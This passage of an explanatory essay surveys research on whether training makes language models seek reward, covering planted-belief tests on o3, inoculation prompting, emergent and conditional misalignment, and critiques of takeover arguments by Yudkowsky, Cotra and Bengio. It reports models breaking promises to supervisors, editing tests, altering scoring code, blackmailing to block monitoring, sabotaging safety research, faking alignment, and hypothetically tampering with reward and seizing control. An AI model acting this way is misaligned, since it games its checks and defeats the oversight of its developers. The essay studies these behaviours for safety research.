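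The late copy sometimes states the choice explicitly in its written reasoning. In one selected attempt, it wrote that OpenAI's leaders treat any broken commitment as a failure, then that the grader runs unit tests and would fail it for leaving the work undone. It promised the supervisor that it would never use the editing tool, but it used the tool anyway.

Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research had trained gpt-oss-120b and another open model, Kimi K2.5, on programming tasks until they learned to edit the files containing the tests. On the comprehension question, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the cheating version. The gaps for Kimi K2.5 were 2 and 15 points, and Redwood already had the impression that Kimi was less inclined to cheat.

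This is hard to explain if cheating is only a set of narrow tricks. The invented documents contained nothing about editing tests, and a trick for editing tests gives a model no reason to write comprehensions when it is told that a grader likes them. gpt-oss-120b, at least, seems to have learned something more general along with the trick.

### Reasons for doubt

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one family of models. A pseudonymous researcher, vigji (December 2026), tried to repeat the finding with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* reports that the effect didn't appear.

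Olmo may not seek reward. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and they concede that a null result on a new model might only mean that the set-up was wrong for that model. A positive result is easier to interpret, so the method is better at detecting reward-seeking than at ruling it out.

Further training on millions of words also produces a new model, but the conclusions are about the old one. Nobody compared the two widely on unrelated tasks to see what else had changed. The team also ran most of the training rounds only once. When they repeated one round five times on a smaller model, the final rates were between 82% and 86%, but the five sets of documents overlapped heavily, and the rates would probably have varied more with fully independent sets. Variation of that size can't explain a gap of 78 points,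 but it could matter for some of the small gaps on individual tasks.

Models that recognise tests are a harder problem. Planting beliefs through training avoids the suspicion that a prompt arouses, and the team searched the models' output and found no clear examples of doubt about the planted beliefs. But a more capable model might notice that someone had tampered with its beliefs and behave as a well-meaning model would, in which case the test would record a small gap for a model it was designed to catch.

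The copies of o3 also predate any safety training, so none of these figures describes the product people used. Most of the tasks were short. The method ranks only the parties it names, so something it left out, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence the model more than the grader does.

### Two routes to the same reward

*Physics of RL*, an essay from 2026, uses a toy model to explain why training would push a language model towards thinking about graders when it could earn its reward by learning each task. The toy model sorts the language model's attempts into those in which it reasons about how it will be graded and acts on that, and those in which it just uses whatever skill it has at the task. Each approach has its own success rate, which improves with practice, and the approach the language model uses more gets more practice.

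In the toy model, reasoning about the grader and ordinary skill at the task can both eventually reach a perfect score, so reasoning about the grader has no permanent advantage. It has to become dominant before ordinary skill catches up, either by starting out more successful or by improving fast enough to prevail from an equal start.

The formula from the robot at the shelf shows what is at stake in that race. Let p be the share of attempts in which the model reasons about its grader, and g the difference in success rate between those attempts and the rest. With a step size of 1, each update raises the log-odds of reasoning about the grader by

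2p(1 − p)g

on average. While p is small, that amounts to lowering 1/p by about 2g.

Suppose the model reasons about its grader in one attempt in 1,000, so 1/p is 1,000. Those attempts succeed 90% of the time and ordinary ones 50%, so g is 0.4. Over the next 500 updates, ordinary attempts steadily improve until they succeed just as often, so g averages 0.2 and then stays at zero. In that time 1/p falls by 2 × 0.2 × 500, or 200. Because the model rarely tries the better strategy, training reinforces it only slightly before its advantage disappears, and the model settles at reasoning about its grader in one attempt in 800.

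Now suppose a model trains on several kinds of task at once, each with its own knack to learn, and half of each push towards grader reasoning on one task carries over to every other task. With nine kinds of task, the combined push is 1 + 8 × 0.5, or five times as strong. Over the same period, 1/p would fall by about 1,000, which is enough for grader reasoning to take over. If grader reasoning starts out ten times rarer, at one attempt in 10,000, about 99 kinds of task are needed, and at one in 100,000, about 999.

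*Physics of RL* reports the same kind of relationship from its own equations. On logarithmic scales, the plot of the variety needed against the starting frequency of reward-seeking is roughly a straight line. A developer can't rely on reward-seeking being rare at the start, because enough variety makes up for that rarity.

The result depends heavily on which skills transfer between tasks. The calculation above assumes that the ordinary knacks don't transfer at all. If they transferred as easily as grader reasoning, they would catch up faster too, and the benefit of variety would disappear. In the essay's fuller simulations, the skill of satisfying graders could also improve and transfer, and variety favoured reward-seeking as long as it had an advantage on average and transferred no worse than the direct skills. One reader objected that arithmetic also generalises widely without being reward-seeking,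 and another that motives tied to a particular context might bring effective strategies to mind more readily.

The essay calls several of its assumptions unrealistic. For example, getting better at programming doesn't help an attempt in the essay's model that begins by thinking about the grader, though in practice it would. Correcting this would make reward-seeking easier to learn. How often the model being trained tries each strategy at the start matters at least as much. The strategies it happens to try early can determine which solution it learns, a pattern that *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls "rich-get-richer".

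Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) aims to replace such arguments with measurements. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the amount of computing held fixed, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. A possible reason, based on the toy model, is that when a fixed budget covers more tasks, each task-specific skill gets less practice, while the general strategy still gets practice on every task.

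A related method uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which divides the change in a trait's average level into selection (how much the trait covaries with success) and transmission (how much the trait itself changes as it is passed on). For a trait that is either present or absent, the selection part is p(1 − p)g, the same product as in the update formula.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on features inside a language model as it trained on school mathematics problems. Over 20 training steps, with each feature's scoring frozen so that only selection could act, the equation predicted the changes accurately. A feature's initial correlation with correct answers helped predict whether it would rise or fall, but not by how much.

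That supports the general mechanism, but none of the features was about graders. If a model tends to mention its grader in long, careful attempts, and those attempts tend to succeed, training will make the mentions more common even if they have no effect. Counting how often a model talks about its grader, as researchers did with o3, therefore can't distinguish useful reasoning about the grader from a verbal habit. The experiment with opposite beliefs can distinguish them, because a verbal habit wouldn't change what the model does.

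### Motives that earn the same score

A model that acts on its beliefs about the grader may seek the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. Højmark and colleagues count both kinds of model as reward-seekers. While someone is grading, both do what they think the grader rewards, and planting a new belief about the grader should change how both behave.

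Redwood Research argues in *Fitness-Seekers* that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should take a wider family of motives just as seriously. The classic reward-seeker wants high reward on the current episode. Another model might want developers to deploy it, and it would also try to score well because developers don't usually release versions that score badly.

Someone could offer each of these models a cheat that would raise its score today but lead developers to withdraw the model when they discovered the cheat next month.

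| What the model wants | Why it tries to score well in training | What it does with the cheat |
|---|---|---|
| High reward on this episode | That is the goal | Takes it, since next month doesn't count |
| Deployment | Developers release versions that score well | Refuses, because the cheat would cost it the release |
| Influence in the distant future | A high score protects its goals and keeps it in use | Refuses, but might accept a cheat that nobody would find |
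| To do the task as the developers meant | It does the work well, and good work usually scores well | Refuses |

Three of the four refuse, so a refusal is weak evidence that a model is well-meaning. Models never face this choice in training, because the reward arrives soon after each episode ends and nothing that happens next month can change the resulting update. Claude Mythos Preview's deliberately imperfect answer is equally hard to interpret. A model that aims only for today's score might make its answer worse on purpose if it expects the grader to penalise suspicious results, and a model with longer-term goals might do the same to avoid an investigation.

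The motives can lead to different behavior after training. A model that wants reward on the current episode may have nothing left to pursue when nobody is grading. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that this could be dangerous, because a model that notices its goal no longer makes sense may reflect and settle on a more ambitious one. If several copies share a memory, one copy that adopts a new goal might pass it to the rest. The essay also predicts that such models will put growing effort into making their work look good, until the work a user inspects is impressive on the surface but has little substance.

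Penalising a reward-seeking model may only correct its beliefs about the grader, leaving the reward-seeking in place. Suppose developers catch such a model breaking promises and train against it. The model could learn to value promises, or it could learn that this grader checks for broken promises. Both lessons fit the new rewards equally well, but only a model that values promises will keep them when it thinks nobody is checking.

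### Turner's forecast so far

Turner has published conditions for accepting that he was wrong. A model produced by ordinary training, rather than by a procedure designed to get this result, would have to choose reward over the intended task more than 70% of the time and try to influence the reward signal itself.

We can compare the 70% with the experiments on planted beliefs by converting their gaps to rates. If a model sides with its grader in a fraction c of attempts, averaged over both beliefs, the gap is 2c − 1, so a rate of 70% corresponds to a gap of 40 points. On the promise task, the late copy of o3 sided with its grader 89% of the time and the early copy 58%. On comprehensions, the ordinary gpt-oss-120b did so about 67% of the time and the cheating version 93%.

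| Evidence | Sides with reward over 70% of the time? | Ordinary training? | Tries to influence the signal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late copy of o3, promise task | Yes, if siding with the grader counts | Mostly: a real training run, before safety training | No |
| gpt-oss-120b after training to cheat | Yes, on code style | No | Yes, by editing tests, which its training rewarded |
| o3 in METR's tests | No: it cheated in about 30% of attempts on one set of tasks and under 1% on another | Yes | Sometimes, by altering scoring code |
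| Anthropic's 2024 model with access to its reward code | No: 0.14% of trials | No | Yes |

No row meets all three conditions, so the forecast stands. The late copy of o3 comes closest, though how close depends on what counts as choosing reward over the task. When it believed that the grader wanted the task finished, it broke its promise 87% of the time, but doing so served both the task and the reward, so this result doesn't show which one it was pursuing. A better test is when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty while OpenAI's leaders wanted the task done. In that case it kept its promise 91% of the time, leaving the task unfinished. A model might do that because it is honest, but this one usually broke the same promise when it believed that honesty scored badly.

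The condition about influencing the signal does the most to keep Turner's forecast from being contradicted, but it may be too strict. It fits his original question of whether trained systems would come to want reward itself and try to take control of the reward button. But a model could base nearly everything it does on its beliefs about the grader and never tamper with the grading machinery, because good work and the occasional lie already score well enough. Such a model would be consistent with Turner's forecast and still be a serious problem for its developers.

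## Whether the meaning attached to a reward changes what a model learns

Suppose two copies of a model cheat on the same programming task in the same way, and the training program gives each a reward of 1. The first copy's instructions didn't mention cheating, while the second copy's instructions allowed it. Under the teaching framing, the copies should learn different lessons, because people use rewards to communicate and the same reward can mean different things.

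Someone who pictures reward as a bare update signal might expect no difference, because the same behaviour earned the same number. But that is a careless reading of the update rule. If x stands for the instructions, the rule is

Δw = α (r − b) ∂ln π(a | x)/∂w

Both copies have the same reward r and action a, but the last term differs because different instructions activate different parts of the network on the way to the same answer. A careful version of the update framing therefore also predicts that the two copies will learn different things.

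The two framings still lead to different predictions about which details matter. If the model learns from what it takes the reward to mean, reversing the message should reverse what it learns, wherever it picked up that understanding. If what it learns depends on what was active during the update, superficial features of the message's wording could matter as much as its meaning.

### Bad behaviour that spreads

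In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues made this comparison using supervised fine-tuning. This method makes a set of example answers more likely, much as a policy-gradient update would if every example had earned the same reward. In their examples, an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't warn the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the trained model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. When the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course, training on the same code didn't have this effect in the original tests.

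Later that year Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found emergent misalignment in reinforcement learning. They trained models on programming environments with loopholes, taken from Anthropic's production training, and told the models about the loopholes. The models learned to cheat, and their bad behavior spread well beyond programming. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and faked agreement with their developers' aims.

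Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misbehaviour from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model used tools to work through a task.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also added text to the training prompt that described the cheating as acceptable. The models still learned to cheat, but Dubiński and colleagues report that the added text reduced the wider misalignment by 75% to 90% in tests that left it out. Anthropic has since begun using the technique to train Claude. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that models learn from human writing to associate cheating with bad character. Rewarding a model for cheating would then strengthen the bad character too, unless the prompt breaks the association.

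Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by hard-coding the expected answers. They then measured misalignment with a score that combined different evaluations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a monitoring system, and in another it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

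Models that learned to cheat under ordinary instructions scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models whose instructions included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" also learned to cheat, but they scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. However, a team at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from such prompts in its replication.

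### Asking for the behaviour you don't want

Adding such text to the training prompt is called inoculation prompting. Two teams introduced the technique in October 2025, in papers with the same main title. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, give a procedure for supervised fine-tuning:

1. Identify the unwanted behaviour in the training examples, such as code that passes a test by returning the one answer the test checks.
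2. Write several instructions that ask for this behaviour.
3. Try them on the model before training, and pick the one that produces the behaviour most often.
4. Add that instruction to the training prompts, leave the answers unchanged, and train.
5. Remove the instruction when people use the model.

They trained a small model, Qwen 2 7B, only on hard-coded solutions. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model became better at writing correct programs than it was before training. It had apparently learned to follow instructions and write valid code without learning to hard-code. Irrelevant instructions, such as one not to use C#, worked much worse.

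The technique also reduced flattery, abusive replies and a false rule about restaurant reviews, but small changes in wording could matter a lot. Telling a model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct made it less likely to agree with wrong solutions later, but telling it to "respond" that way worked much less well.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) illustrated this selectivity in *Inoculation Prompting* by training GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When the prompts asked for capitals instead, it later answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

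The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" nearly eliminated the emergent misalignment that three sets of training examples otherwise caused. One set contained only examples of odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

To test whether the prompt's meaning mattered, Tan and colleagues first trained another model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then trained it on capitalised Spanish with "You are Bob" in the prompts. This suppressed Spanish about as well as a prompt that mentioned Spanish. The name Bob had no connection with Spanish before the first round of training, so the prompt must have worked because the model had learned to answer it in Spanish. "You are Alice" suppressed capitals much less effectively, and the team couldn't explain why.

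### Why a request weakens the lesson

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model less. The update rule for our robot has the same property. Rewarding an action of probability p raises its logit in proportion to 1 − p, so the logit hardly changes for an action the robot already takes nearly every time.

Wichers and colleagues turn the idea into a rough formula for how much the unwanted behaviour changes when the instruction is absent:

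change = k × (T\* − Tₛ)

Here T\* is the level of the behaviour that training pushes towards, and Tₛ is the level the instruction produces before training. The number k is the share of the change that carries over to prompts without the instruction.

Suppose a model cheats 5% of the time by default and 80% of the time when asked to, and training pushes cheating to 95%. Training without the instruction raises the default rate from 5% to 95%. Training with the instruction raises cheating by only 15 points, from 80% to 95%, and if that whole increase carries over to the default, the model will cheat 20% of the time when it isn't asked to. If the instruction already made the model cheat 95% of the time, training would leave the default at 5%.

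In a test with GPT-4.1 mini, k was close to 1 across 32 combinations of traits and prompts. The formula also explains why inoculation sometimes blocks a wanted trait. When the training answers were both empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness also kept the model from learning empathy, because playful answers tend to be empathetic.

Instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. This pattern doesn't explain a fifth case, in which none of the instructions got Qwen 2 to cheat before training, yet they still protected it from learning to cheat.

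*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) calls the mechanism "explaining away": behaviour that the prompt accounts for need not be attributed to the model. Similarly, someone watching an actor be rude on stage might attribute the rudeness to the role. But the formula applies even if the model doesn't reason about its reward or know that it gets one. Context matters, as the teaching framing predicted, but the update framing gives a simpler explanation of how.

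### Bringing the behaviour back

Training with an inoculation prompt could also teach a model to behave badly only when given that prompt. The bad behaviour would then not appear in ordinary tests, though the model could still produce it. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment.

Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions with harmless answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for an unusual answer format. When asked its name in that format, a model trained without an inoculation instruction said it was Hitler 31% of the time. When the training prompts included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven of ten training runs produced models that did so at most 1% of the time. But when the researchers added the instruction to the test prompts,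 the rate rose to nearly 100%.

Other prompts had a similar effect. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models called themselves Hitler up to 90% of the time. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back at substantial rates.

The teaching framing doesn't easily explain the effect of that last prompt, because a pupil who had understood the original instruction would take "never" as a reason not to play Hitler. The result makes more sense if the updates tied the persona to whatever the instruction activated in the network, since the opposite instruction shares most of its words and probably produces many of the same activations.

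*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) provides some support for this explanation. Prompts that brought back more of a suppressed behaviour also produced internal activity more similar to the inoculation prompt's. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than textual similarity did, but the evidence is correlational and covers only two behaviours. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a model learned to associate misbehaviour with an invented word. The prompt often still triggered the misbehaviour when it was negated or when English synonyms replaced the word.

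The Hitler experiment used answers that the model hadn't written, whereas in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts. To get closer to reinforcement learning, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions. After training on another model's examples, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when given the exact inoculation prompt. The rate was 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written the examples itself, and prompts with a similar or opposite meaning no longer had any effect.

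The rate in DeepSeek-V3.1 also fell, from 18.4% to 3.1%, when the training examples came from a model that wrote out its reasoning before each answer. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the reasoning acts as further inoculation because it gives an innocent explanation for each wrong answer. But the rate was only 6.3% when they deleted the reasoning and kept the answers, so most of the improvement must have another cause.

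MacDiarmid's models learned from their own attempts and reasoned throughout, which may be why inoculation worked so well. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test full reinforcement learning, so we don't know how much conditional misalignment inoculation leaves in that setting.

Inoculation prompting also requires developers to know which behaviour to ask for, and the model has to comply. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), inoculation prompts often failed to produce the bad behaviour they described, perhaps because the untrained model refused harmful requests. Wichers and colleagues found signs that the protection weakens with longer training. Two of the six models they tested also became more willing to misbehave when asked to.

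### Changing what the model believes beforehand

If what a model learns depends on how it interprets a reward, it shouldn't need a reminder in every prompt that cheating is acceptable. It could read this beforehand and interpret its later rewards accordingly.

Jose and Stastny tested this by training Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 invented documents before reinforcement learning. The documents presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debates and rated its own cheating more favourably.

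It then learned to cheat under ordinary instructions and became more misaligned than models that hadn't read the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models. The documents had made the model somewhat more willing to use blackmail even before it learned to cheat, but the difference in misalignment remained when the researchers left out the blackmail test.

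This result is the strongest evidence here against a simple teaching account. The model appeared to believe that cheating was acceptable, yet rewarding it for cheating still made its behavior worse. Inoculation prompts generally still worked on models trained on the documents, as we would expect if the text has to be active during the update. But the study used only one model and one training environment, and a larger or better-designed set of documents might have a greater effect.

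Jose and Stastny suggest that this is because documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one. In a second experiment, they wrote roughly 19,000 documents that described reward-hacking models as consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. Ordinary copies of Llama had not become noticeably more consequentialist after learning to cheat. But a copy trained on these documents gave consequentialist reasons much more often after it learned to cheat, although the reward did not favour such reasons.

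So what a model has read about the kind of AI that cheats can affect what it becomes when it gets rewarded for cheating.

### Acting out the stereotype

Turner worries that language models will act out the stereotype of reward-hungry AI they have read about, which would be a case of what he calls self-fulfilling misalignment. If he is right, the drug metaphor partly causes the behaviour it describes.

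Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of whether writing about AI has this sort of effect. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed in how much they read about AI and in how the AI behaved:

- One model read ordinary web text.
- For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, along with stories about malevolent non-human minds such as HAL 9000.
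- Two more models read ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In one set of documents AI systems misbehaved in high-stakes situations, and in the other they behaved well.

The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios, divided into two groups, and asked it to choose between two actions, one of them misaligned. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first group but not the second.

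| What the model read | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about AI clearly made a difference, but those describing good behaviour had a much larger effect than those describing bad behaviour. Random choice would produce the misaligned action 50% of the time, so a rate of 51% is little evidence that the model had taken on the role of a villain. On the second group of questions, the documents about misbehaving AI made no difference.

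All the models then went through the same further training to make them helpful and safe. When prompted to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model initially trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on text about well-behaved AI. But the model trained on extra stories about misbehaving AI also ended up behaving better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. If so, removing every story about reward-seeking machines might do less good than adding stories about machines that behave well.

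### From general misbehaviour to reward

The questions covered deception, flattery, the pursuit of power and similar topics. They didn't separately measure whether a model would choose reward over its task, and the invented documents didn't compare different ways of describing reward. The further training didn't include reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show whether reward would strengthen a tendency learned from text.

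A toy model by Geodesic, the research group where several of the same researchers work, shows how reinforcement learning could amplify an initial difference between motives. Suppose a language model acts on a wish to help in 20% of attempts and on a wish for a high score in 10%. Attempts driven by either motive always succeed, and the remaining 70% fail. The average update for each motive is p(r − r̄), where p is its share of attempts, r is its reward and r̄ is the average reward across all attempts. Both motives have the same advantage, r − r̄, but the update for the wish to help is initially twice as large because that motive is twice as common. By the time 99% of attempts succeed, the wish to help accounts for about 92% of attempts and the wish for a high score for about 7%. Reversing the starting shares would reverse the outcome.

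On this account, stories about AI could matter a great deal even if they only changed which motive was more common at the start. But the calculation assumes that both motives earn exactly the same reward. If the wish for a high score also led the model to find loopholes that earned more reward, it could eventually become the more common motive even if it started out less common.

Evidence is mixed on whether the effects of such documents survive reinforcement learning. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites one study in which improvements from documents about an AI's values persisted through reinforcement learning, and another by OpenAI researchers in which similar effects tended to disappear as models learned to reason. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) adds first-person reflections on values to about 10% of a model's training documents from the start of training. It measures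 how well the model follows those values, handles moral dilemmas and resists attempts to make it misbehave, but not what the model does to get reward.

Researchers could test the hypothesis about reward directly by training one model on text in which AI systems crave reward and another on text in which reward only adjusts them. They could then give both models the same reinforcement learning and plant opposite beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3. If the stereotype matters, the first model should more often do what it believes the grader rewards.

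The o3 results suggest that pretraining on human writing isn't the whole explanation. The early and late copies had the same pretraining, but the late copy responded much more strongly to what it believed its grader would favor. The model may have learned the idea of pleasing a grader from human writing, but something in its later training made that idea affect its behavior more.

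## Whether the word "reward" misled safety researchers

Alex Turner thinks talk of reward has misled people as well as language models. In his view, the word made it seem obvious to safety researchers that a trained system would want reward. AI researchers began worrying about their own vocabulary decades earlier.

### A main loop called G0034

The computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained about programmers who name part of a program after what they hope it does. A researcher might call a program's main loop UNDERSTAND. The name doesn't change what the loop computes, but it "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it carried out some part of understanding.

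A name could also describe the mechanism, as NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER does. The researcher would then have to argue that finding intersections in a network amounts to understanding, and others could disagree. McDermott also criticized Conniver, a programming language he had helped design, for calling its multiple databases "contexts". He thought the name was dumb because it implied that understanding a sentence in context would be easy.

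According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, the paper focused on three mistakes, including these "wishful mnemonics". *wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts that the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell later revived the phrase for one of the fallacies in her own list of fallacies about AI.

"Reward" can beg the question just as "UNDERSTAND" does. If we ask whether a robot will want its reward, the ordinary meaning of the word already suggests that it will. But "reward" isn't wishful in quite the same way, since few safety researchers hope that a robot will crave it.

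### Turner's list of suspect words

In 2023 Turner objected to "agent", the usual word for a system trained by reinforcement learning. Throughout his doctorate he had accepted that reinforcement learning tends to create agents and that other kinds of training don't. He then asked why one kind of weight update should produce more planning than another, and found mostly weak reasons. Researchers had been calling policies agents since at least 1995, long before anyone could have studied today's networks. Turner compared this to a detective calling one of the suspects "criminal", and recommended the word "policy" instead. He still leaned towards thinking that reinforcement learning encourages the pursuit of goals, but he wanted evidence beyond the name.

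His 2024 essay *Dreams of AI alignment* quotes McDermott at length and lists about twenty suspect terms. The table covers five that he has criticised.

| Term | What it refers to | What it can suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | A number that scales an update | Something the system likes |
| Agent | The trained policy | A system with a will of its own |
| Incentivised | Earning more reward for some behaviour | Knowing about the reward and acting to get it |
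| Discount rate | How much less later rewards count in training | How much less the system cares about the future |
| Optimal policy | The policy with the highest expected return | A good or clever policy |

"Incentivised" is an especially ambiguous word. A bonus makes a salesperson work harder because she knows about it beforehand. A policy-gradient algorithm uses reward to change the policy after it has acted, whether or not the policy anticipated the reward. "Training incentivises the model to lie" may therefore mean only that lies would receive high reward.

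In a comment on the essay, Turner estimated that he had lost about 3,000 hours to such "word games", roughly a year and a half of full-time work. He has said elsewhere that he misspent thousands of hours proving theorems about power-seeking because he had absorbed the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward-maximisers.

### Replacing the word

Turner had already tried McDermott's remedy in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, where he renamed the robot's button a "cognition-updater". We can test anyone's argument the same way by replacing "reward" with "reinforcement" or "update signal" and checking whether each step still follows.

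If we replace "reward" with "update", the sentence "We rewarded the robot for picking up rubbish, so it will want more reward" becomes "We updated the robot for picking up rubbish, so it will want more updates." The second version obviously needs another premise. The conclusion might still be true, because the robot could have come to want updates for some reason the sentence leaves out. This test also doesn't count against an author who openly supposes that a system wants reward and asks what would happen next.

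Turner's main target was Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), often called the "List of Lethalities", which gives reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would kill everyone. In the passage on reward, Yudkowsky argues that a reward signal from people doesn't reliably measure whether an AI did what they wanted, because the AI could also get a high signal by deceiving or replacing them. He adds that even if training made the AI want exactly that signal, an AGI that pursued it strongly would kill us.

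The argument works equally well with "update signal" in place of "reward", because the words "even if" mark the AI's desire for it as an assumption. Two items earlier, Yudkowsky denies that training hard on an exact target makes an AI pursue that target. His example is that people don't pursue genetic fitness, although evolution selected for it. So the passage on reward covers only the case where training does make the signal the AI's goal, which would be disastrous. If training doesn't do that, we don't know what the goal will be. The text doesn't support Turner's claim that Yudkowsky seemed to treat reward-seeking as true by the definition of reinforcement learning.

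Turner's case against the next item on the list is stronger. In that item, Yudkowsky warns that a powerful AI pursuing some function of its sense data or reward would have a motive to kill everyone and keep "control of your reward button forever after". He also says that current methods, to the extent they work at all, can aim an AI only at such functions, and that an AI would come to care about the world beyond them only by accident. After the substitution, his claim becomes that training can reliably make a system care about its own update signal. Turner replies that nobody knows how to do that either.

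### Cotra's model and Bengio's bear

Ajeya Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures*, makes a longer argument about an imaginary company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex on human feedback across many kinds of task. She assumes for the sake of argument that Magma races ahead, that this training can produce a system able to do scientific research by itself, and that Magma takes only the obvious safety precautions. With "reinforcement" in place of "reward", her argument runs like this:

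1. Evaluators make systematic mistakes, so deceiving them sometimes earns more reinforcement than honesty.
2. Alex understands people and its own training well enough to notice these occasions. Training therefore strengthens a strategy of looking good to evaluators and deceiving them when that pays, which Cotra calls "playing the training game".
3. Magma then puts many copies of Alex to work on research, and people lose track of what they are doing. Alex goes on making plans to increase its reinforcement, and the best plan is now to seize control of whatever provides it.
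4. If Alex has other motives instead, most of them would also be better served if people could no longer retrain it or shut it down.

The first step still holds. The second requires Alex to try deception during training, because an update can't strengthen behaviour that never occurs, but this was also true of the original wording. Cotra also defines "incentivized" in a footnote to mean only that Alex would earn more reward by playing the training game than by behaving otherwise. She treats whether training would find that behaviour as a separate question, and she thinks it would.

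The word "reward" helped most with the third step. It isn't obvious why a system that learned to look good to its evaluators would go on to pursue reinforcement in a new setting. Cotra calls this "a natural generalization to expect" but doesn't present it as certain. If Alex did pursue reward, she suggests, it might care about a number in a data centre, people entering a high number, or people believing that Alex is doing well. She thinks a powerful enough Alex could eventually secure any of these better by taking control.

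In the discussion of his 2024 essay, Turner said that Cotra relies heavily on the word "reward" when she predicts how an AI will generalise. A commenter whom Turner addressed as Ryan disagreed, replying that one could write "thing that resulted in reinforcement" instead and the argument "would stand totally fine". Ryan did not accept every part of the argument, though. He thought an AI was very unlikely to care about the number in the data centre, and that another copy of the model, trained to recognise bad actions, might be enough to stop this kind of takeover.

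Turner is right about the third step, but the fourth means that Cotra's conclusion doesn't depend on it. Her conclusion still requires Alex to have long-term ambitions of some kind. A critic could deny that without mentioning reward, for example by arguing that training builds a collection of narrow habits.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, does less well on the test. It compares an AI to a bear cub that learns tricks for fish. Once it is a full-grown grizzly, the bear realises that it can simply take the fish from the trainer's hands. Similarly, an AI that understands computers may notice that each of its past successes ended with a high value in a certain memory location. Given the chance, it could write the value there itself, and it would have reason to hide this plan until people could no longer stop it.

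Bengio and colleagues describe the AI in this argument as "reward-motivated", and the reasoning is sound for such an AI. But they also state as fact that a trained agent goes on trying to maximise the rewards it anticipates, even when none will come. With "update signal" substituted for "reward", this becomes the disputed claim that a trained system goes on trying to maximise an update signal, and they give no argument for it at that point.

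The bear analogy makes the gap easy to miss. The trainer chose fish because the bear already wanted it, whereas an untrained network has no desire for a high number in a computer's memory. Bengio and colleagues also call tampering the "uniquely correct" way for the AI to generalise, which holds if the standard is long-run reward. But the AI's past successes are consistent with both "do what people ask" and "get a high value into memory", and the same paper describes tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the AI has learned the wrong goal.

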